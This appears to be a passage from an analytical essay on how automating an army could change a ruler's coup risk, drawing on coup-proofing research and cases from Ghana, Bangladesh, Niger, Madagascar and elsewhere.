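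Automation might help most with a shortage of good officers. Fravel notes that Chinese officers usually serve three to five years at one grade before promotion, and that the purges have cut the pool of candidates for the highest commands by more than a third. Software can be fielded without that wait, and the PLA doesn't have to develop all of it. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds that the PLA is adopting commercially available language models, so it can benefit from civilian progress even if its own experts fall behind.

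New commanders could also solve part of the problem without automation. Joel Wuthnow, a CSIS contributor, expects the next generation of Chinese commanders to be better educated and more comfortable with technology than their predecessors. He thinks they could make the PLA more dangerous by the late 2020s, partly because they may be less able to resist Xi if he becomes too optimistic about a war. In that case, the PLA would have competent officers to work with AI, but Xi might still hear too little bad news.

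China and Ukraine provide much less evidence about how much keeping rival armies reduces military effectiveness. Machines from two separate forces could exchange data instantly, but a ruler who keeps two forces so that one can stop the other has a reason to forbid it.

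## What could happen while an army is being automated?

A ruler who decides to automate his army will depend on human officers for years while factories build the machines and engineers test them. Those officers would see machines taking over their work while they still had tanks, so the transition could be dangerous for the ruler even if the finished force would obey him. No army has gone through this transition, so any account of it has to be inferred from how officers have treated rival human forces.

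The closest human parallel to the first automated units is a new presidential guard or militia. The automated units would probably answer to the ruler, receive money the army wanted and be able to fight the army if it rebelled.

### How armies react to a new rival

Erica De Bruin has done the most detailed research on counterbalancing. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book on preventing coups, De Bruin (2021) describes using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She noted who supervised each force, what weapons it had and where it was based, so she could identify the forces that might stop a coup. Her method measures counterbalancing better than the counts of ground troops that Pilster and Böhmelt used.

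De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not make them less common. In Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president*, she reports that coups fail nearly twice as often against regimes with three or more security forces as against regimes with fewer. This comparison does not seem to control for other differences between the regimes, which may explain part of the gap.

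She also examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. Rival forces mattered mainly because some of their members fought back, and much less because they made the plot harder to coordinate. Coup leaders usually want to disband a rival force or put it under the army, so its members have a reason to resist even if they dislike the ruler.

Creating a new force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. According to The Strategy Bridge, new popular militias and intelligence services account for this increase. New presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

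Ghana shows that a presidential guard can still help provoke a coup. Its first leader, Kwame Nkrumah, bought Soviet arms and set up a Soviet-trained guard, although the British had trained most of his officers. The army overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad. RANE's *The Devious Art of Securing Influence in Africa* (2016) links his downfall to the army's old ties to Britain. Ghana was also in economic trouble, so the guard was probably only one of the officers' reasons.

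De Bruin could not rule out that the danger of a coup comes before the creation of a new force. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a new force, and the plotters may then act as they had already planned. The statistics would look the same as if the new force had provoked them.

### Why officers might act early

Automation could give officers a stronger reason to attempt a coup early than an ordinary guard does, because a guard takes some of the army's money, while machines could eventually take most of its jobs. Suppose a general values ruling the country at 100 and his present post at 30. A coup has a 40 per cent chance of success, and he subtracts 15 for the risk of prison or death. The coup is worth 40 − 15, or 25, which is less than his post, so he stays loyal.

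The ruler then announces a large automated force, and the general expects his post to be worth only 20. A coup is now the better choice for him, even though it is no easier than before. Once the machines are in place, the coup's chance of success might fall to 10 per cent, which would make it worth −5. The general would then stay loyal even if his post were worth nothing. In this example, the ruler is in danger only from the time he announces the force until it is in place.

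A ruler who is automating his army could promise to protect his officers' pay and rank. But the officers would find the promise hard to believe, because he would have little reason to keep it after the machines arrived. He might do better to start with jobs that few officers want, such as clearing mines, or to wait until the officers are too weak to object.

Some rulers do seem to wait for such a moment. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, November 2025) proposes that dictators who risk retaliation from the army divide their armed forces after a coup has failed. Kyzym used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with changes over the same period in countries that did not. Failed coups led to a moderate but statistically significant increase in counterbalancing.

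Kyzym uses Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples. After officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government purged the Turkish armed forces and moved the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, fully under the interior ministry. A failed coup exposes many of the ruler's enemies and gives him an excuse to remove them. It also makes him more afraid, so Kyzym's research design cannot easily distinguish the effect of a better opportunity from that of a stronger motive. Under either explanation, a ruler would be most likely to begin automating his guard soon after surviving a coup.

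### A few automated units in a human army

In an army of 100,000 soldiers and 200 automated vehicles, the same officers as before could stage a coup, and automation would give them a new grievance and a reason to hurry. The ruler's human guard and any loyal brigades could stop them, with some help from the machines. He would still need all his old measures, from promoting officers for loyalty to limiting exercises, because soldiers would still control nearly all the country's weapons.

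Where the ruler puts the 200 vehicles may matter more than how many he has. A coup usually succeeds if the plotters capture the ruler and fails otherwise. In November 1960, rebel paratroopers surrounded Ngo Dinh Diem's palace in Saigon. His guard held them off while he pretended to negotiate, and loyal troops from outside the city arrived in time to save him.

Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the founding president of Bangladesh, had raised a much larger counterweight, a militia of up to 30,000 men, but had no proper guard at his house. In August 1975, junior officers with a few hundred soldiers killed him there before the militia could help.

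Forty automated vehicles at the palace could therefore be more useful to a ruler than 4,000 on a border 800 kilometres away. At 40 kilometres an hour, the larger force would need 20 hours to reach him. Armed drones travelling at 130 kilometres an hour could arrive in about six, but they could not clear plotters out of a ministry without destroying it. The small force at the palace only has to hold out until help arrives, but it is no use without that help.

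Human guards have their own reasons to fight, whereas machines fight only if instructed to. If plotters cut the ruler's communications, an automated guard would therefore need standing orders to resist. Plotters could not bargain with the machines, as they might with guardsmen who want to keep their jobs, but they could bargain with the maintenance crew.

The human guards might resent the new unit most, since it would be doing their job, and they are also best placed to seize the ruler. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, who had reportedly planned to replace its commander, Abdourahamane Tchiani. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) reports that Liberia's chief of staff, Prince C. Johnson III, responded by urging governments in the region to limit the power of such units. A ruler who plans to replace his guards with machines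 would therefore have reason to keep them from learning of the plan early.

### A mixed force

When machines do about half the fighting, more kinds of people could stage a coup. Officers of the remaining human brigades could still try, but they would have to defeat the automated forces or win over the people who direct them. Those people could also attempt a coup.

Technical troops would matter much more than they do in most armies. They have already helped to bring down a government in Madagascar. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) describes CAPSAT as an army unit that handles personnel, logistics and technical services rather than fighting at the front. On 11 October 2025, after more than two weeks of youth-led protests, its officers urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot and declared that all orders to the army would now come from their headquarters. President Andry Rajoelina reportedly left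 the country the next day. On 14 October the unit announced that it had taken power, according to Money for Madagascar (2025).

A risk analyst told DW that Rajoelina had put loyalists in other units but that CAPSAT had remained independent of him. CAPSAT had helped bring him to power in 2009, so he had good reason to know what it could do. The crowds in the streets may have mattered more than the unit's control of supplies. But in a mixed force, such troops would also keep the machines running, and a ruler who considered loyalty only when picking combat commanders could overlook them.

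While an army is partly automated, its human soldiers and its automated forces could each help stop a coup by the other. This gives the ruler some protection but also makes a civil war more likely. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to do so when an armed counterweight exists. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. A more recent example of fighting between rival forces is the war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces.

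Machines could make such a war worse. Soldiers usually try to avoid killing other soldiers from their own country, which is why many coups end quickly when one side sees it is losing. Automated units would not hold back for that reason unless somebody had instructed them to. Officers who knew this might be less willing to attempt a coup, but those who tried anyway would face a bloodier fight.

At this stage, the ruler would still need most of his old measures against coups. He would watch and rotate his brigade commanders, and he would also have to choose the machines' crews for loyalty. He might stop the human and automated halves of the army from sharing data or training together, so the mixed force could fight worse than one would expect from either half alone. If so, some rulers may stop automating at this point and keep an army that is hard to use in a coup but fights poorly in a war.

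### A mostly automated force

Once machines do most of the fighting, an ordinary officer has few troops to lead against the ruler. The main danger to the ruler comes from keyholders, probably working with a politically acceptable partner, and from the few armed people still close to him. He could let his remaining officers train together and stay in their posts, because they would have little means of staging a coup. He would have more reason to promote keyholders for loyalty, rotate them and monitor them, which might harm their work as much as it harmed the officers' work.

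A coup would probably be rarer at this stage but harder to reverse. During the 1960 coup attempt in South Vietnam, Diem could call on divisions outside the capital, but a ruler whose whole army had accepted someone else's orders might have no loyal forces to call on.

Capturing the ruler could also become more valuable. When soldiers in Mali detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in 2020, he announced his resignation on television that night. Officers who see such a broadcast can judge whether the president is speaking freely. An automated force that checks only whether a code is valid would obey orders that a ruler gave at gunpoint. Its designers could include a second code that signals duress, but the people close enough to capture the ruler might know about it.

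### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Rulers also fall because soldiers will not shoot at crowds. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, report that a peaceful campaign's chances improve substantially if the security forces defect. They count soldiers as defecting when they stand by instead of carrying out orders to repress. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make such shirking more likely, along with public criticism of the regime. Desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns.

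Mujibur Rahman's daughter, Sheikh Hasina, lost power this way in 2024. She had governed Bangladesh for 15 years when students began protesting in July against a quota for government jobs. On 4 August, at least 91 people died in clashes, and her government imposed an indefinite curfew. Reuters' *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* reports that the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals that night and they decided not to fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. The next day, tens of thousands of people marched into the centre of Dhaka, and Hasina fled to India.

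The general was related to Hasina by marriage, but this did not save her. A retired brigadier told Reuters that the troops were very uneasy, which had probably put pressure on their chief. The Week's *Revealed* (2026) relays a report from the newspaper Prothom Alo that officers at a meeting on 3 August argued that the army's weapons were too deadly to use on civilians, because one round from an armoured carrier could kill five to seven people. This account flatters the army, and the generals may also have expected to do well enough under the next government, like the competent army in Paine's model.

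Automation reduces the number of people who must agree to carry out a ruler's orders. Suppose that only 2 per cent of an army of 150,000, or 3,000 soldiers, would fire on a crowd. A ruler who needs 20,000 willing soldiers to hold his capital would fail. If 1,000 operators of remote-controlled machines could do the same work, he would have three times as many willing people as he needed, provided he could identify them. He would have to choose carefully, because each operator who refused would remove as much force as 20 soldiers refusing.

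An automated force could need only a handful of people to give the order and some mechanics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that soldiers' empathy for civilians and their tiredness would no longer limit the violence. Riot-control machines with less lethal weapons would also remove the objection that Bangladesh's officers reportedly raised.

Early in the transition, however, the effect could be the opposite. De Bruin cites research finding that counterbalancing makes regular soldiers more likely to abandon a ruler during mass protests, because they resent the favoured force and often think they would do better under a new government. In Tunisia in 2010–11, army officers would not use force to save President Ben Ali, and his police could not keep him in power alone. A ruler with 200 automated vehicles could likewise alienate his army before he had enough machines to manage without it.

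Soldiers' reaction to a new force may depend on why it was created. Peace Science Digest summarises research that distinguishes forces created to prevent coups from those created to specialise in a particular task. In an average country, the estimated likelihood of defection in a given year of an uprising fell from 76 per cent with minimal specialisation to 14 per cent with a moderate amount. Countries with specialised forces may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of this difference. But the research suggests that soldiers might accept automated air defences more easily than an automated palace guard.

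### What to look for

These expectations about automated units would be easier to believe if events like the ones in the table began to happen.

| Situation | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| First automated units | More coup attempts soon after a ruler announces an automated guard, by officers who complain about it | Officers accept the guard as readily as they accept new tanks |
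| Mixed force | Fewer successful coups, but more failed ones that turn into long fighting | Rulers let human and automated units train together freely, and no coups follow |
| Mostly automated force | Rulers purge engineers more than brigade commanders | Officers with few troops of their own still overthrow rulers |
| Uprisings | Governments survive mass protests after their soldiers refuse to fire | Operators and mechanics refuse as often as soldiers did, and governments fall |

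A few cases would be weak evidence, because coups are rare and the rulers who automate first may be those already most in danger. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing rulers who received their machines on time with rulers whose orders for the same machines were delayed at the factory. They could start with remote-controlled drones, which dozens of countries already own. If the comparison with counterweights is right, officers should object more where the drones belong to a palace guard than where they belong to the air force.
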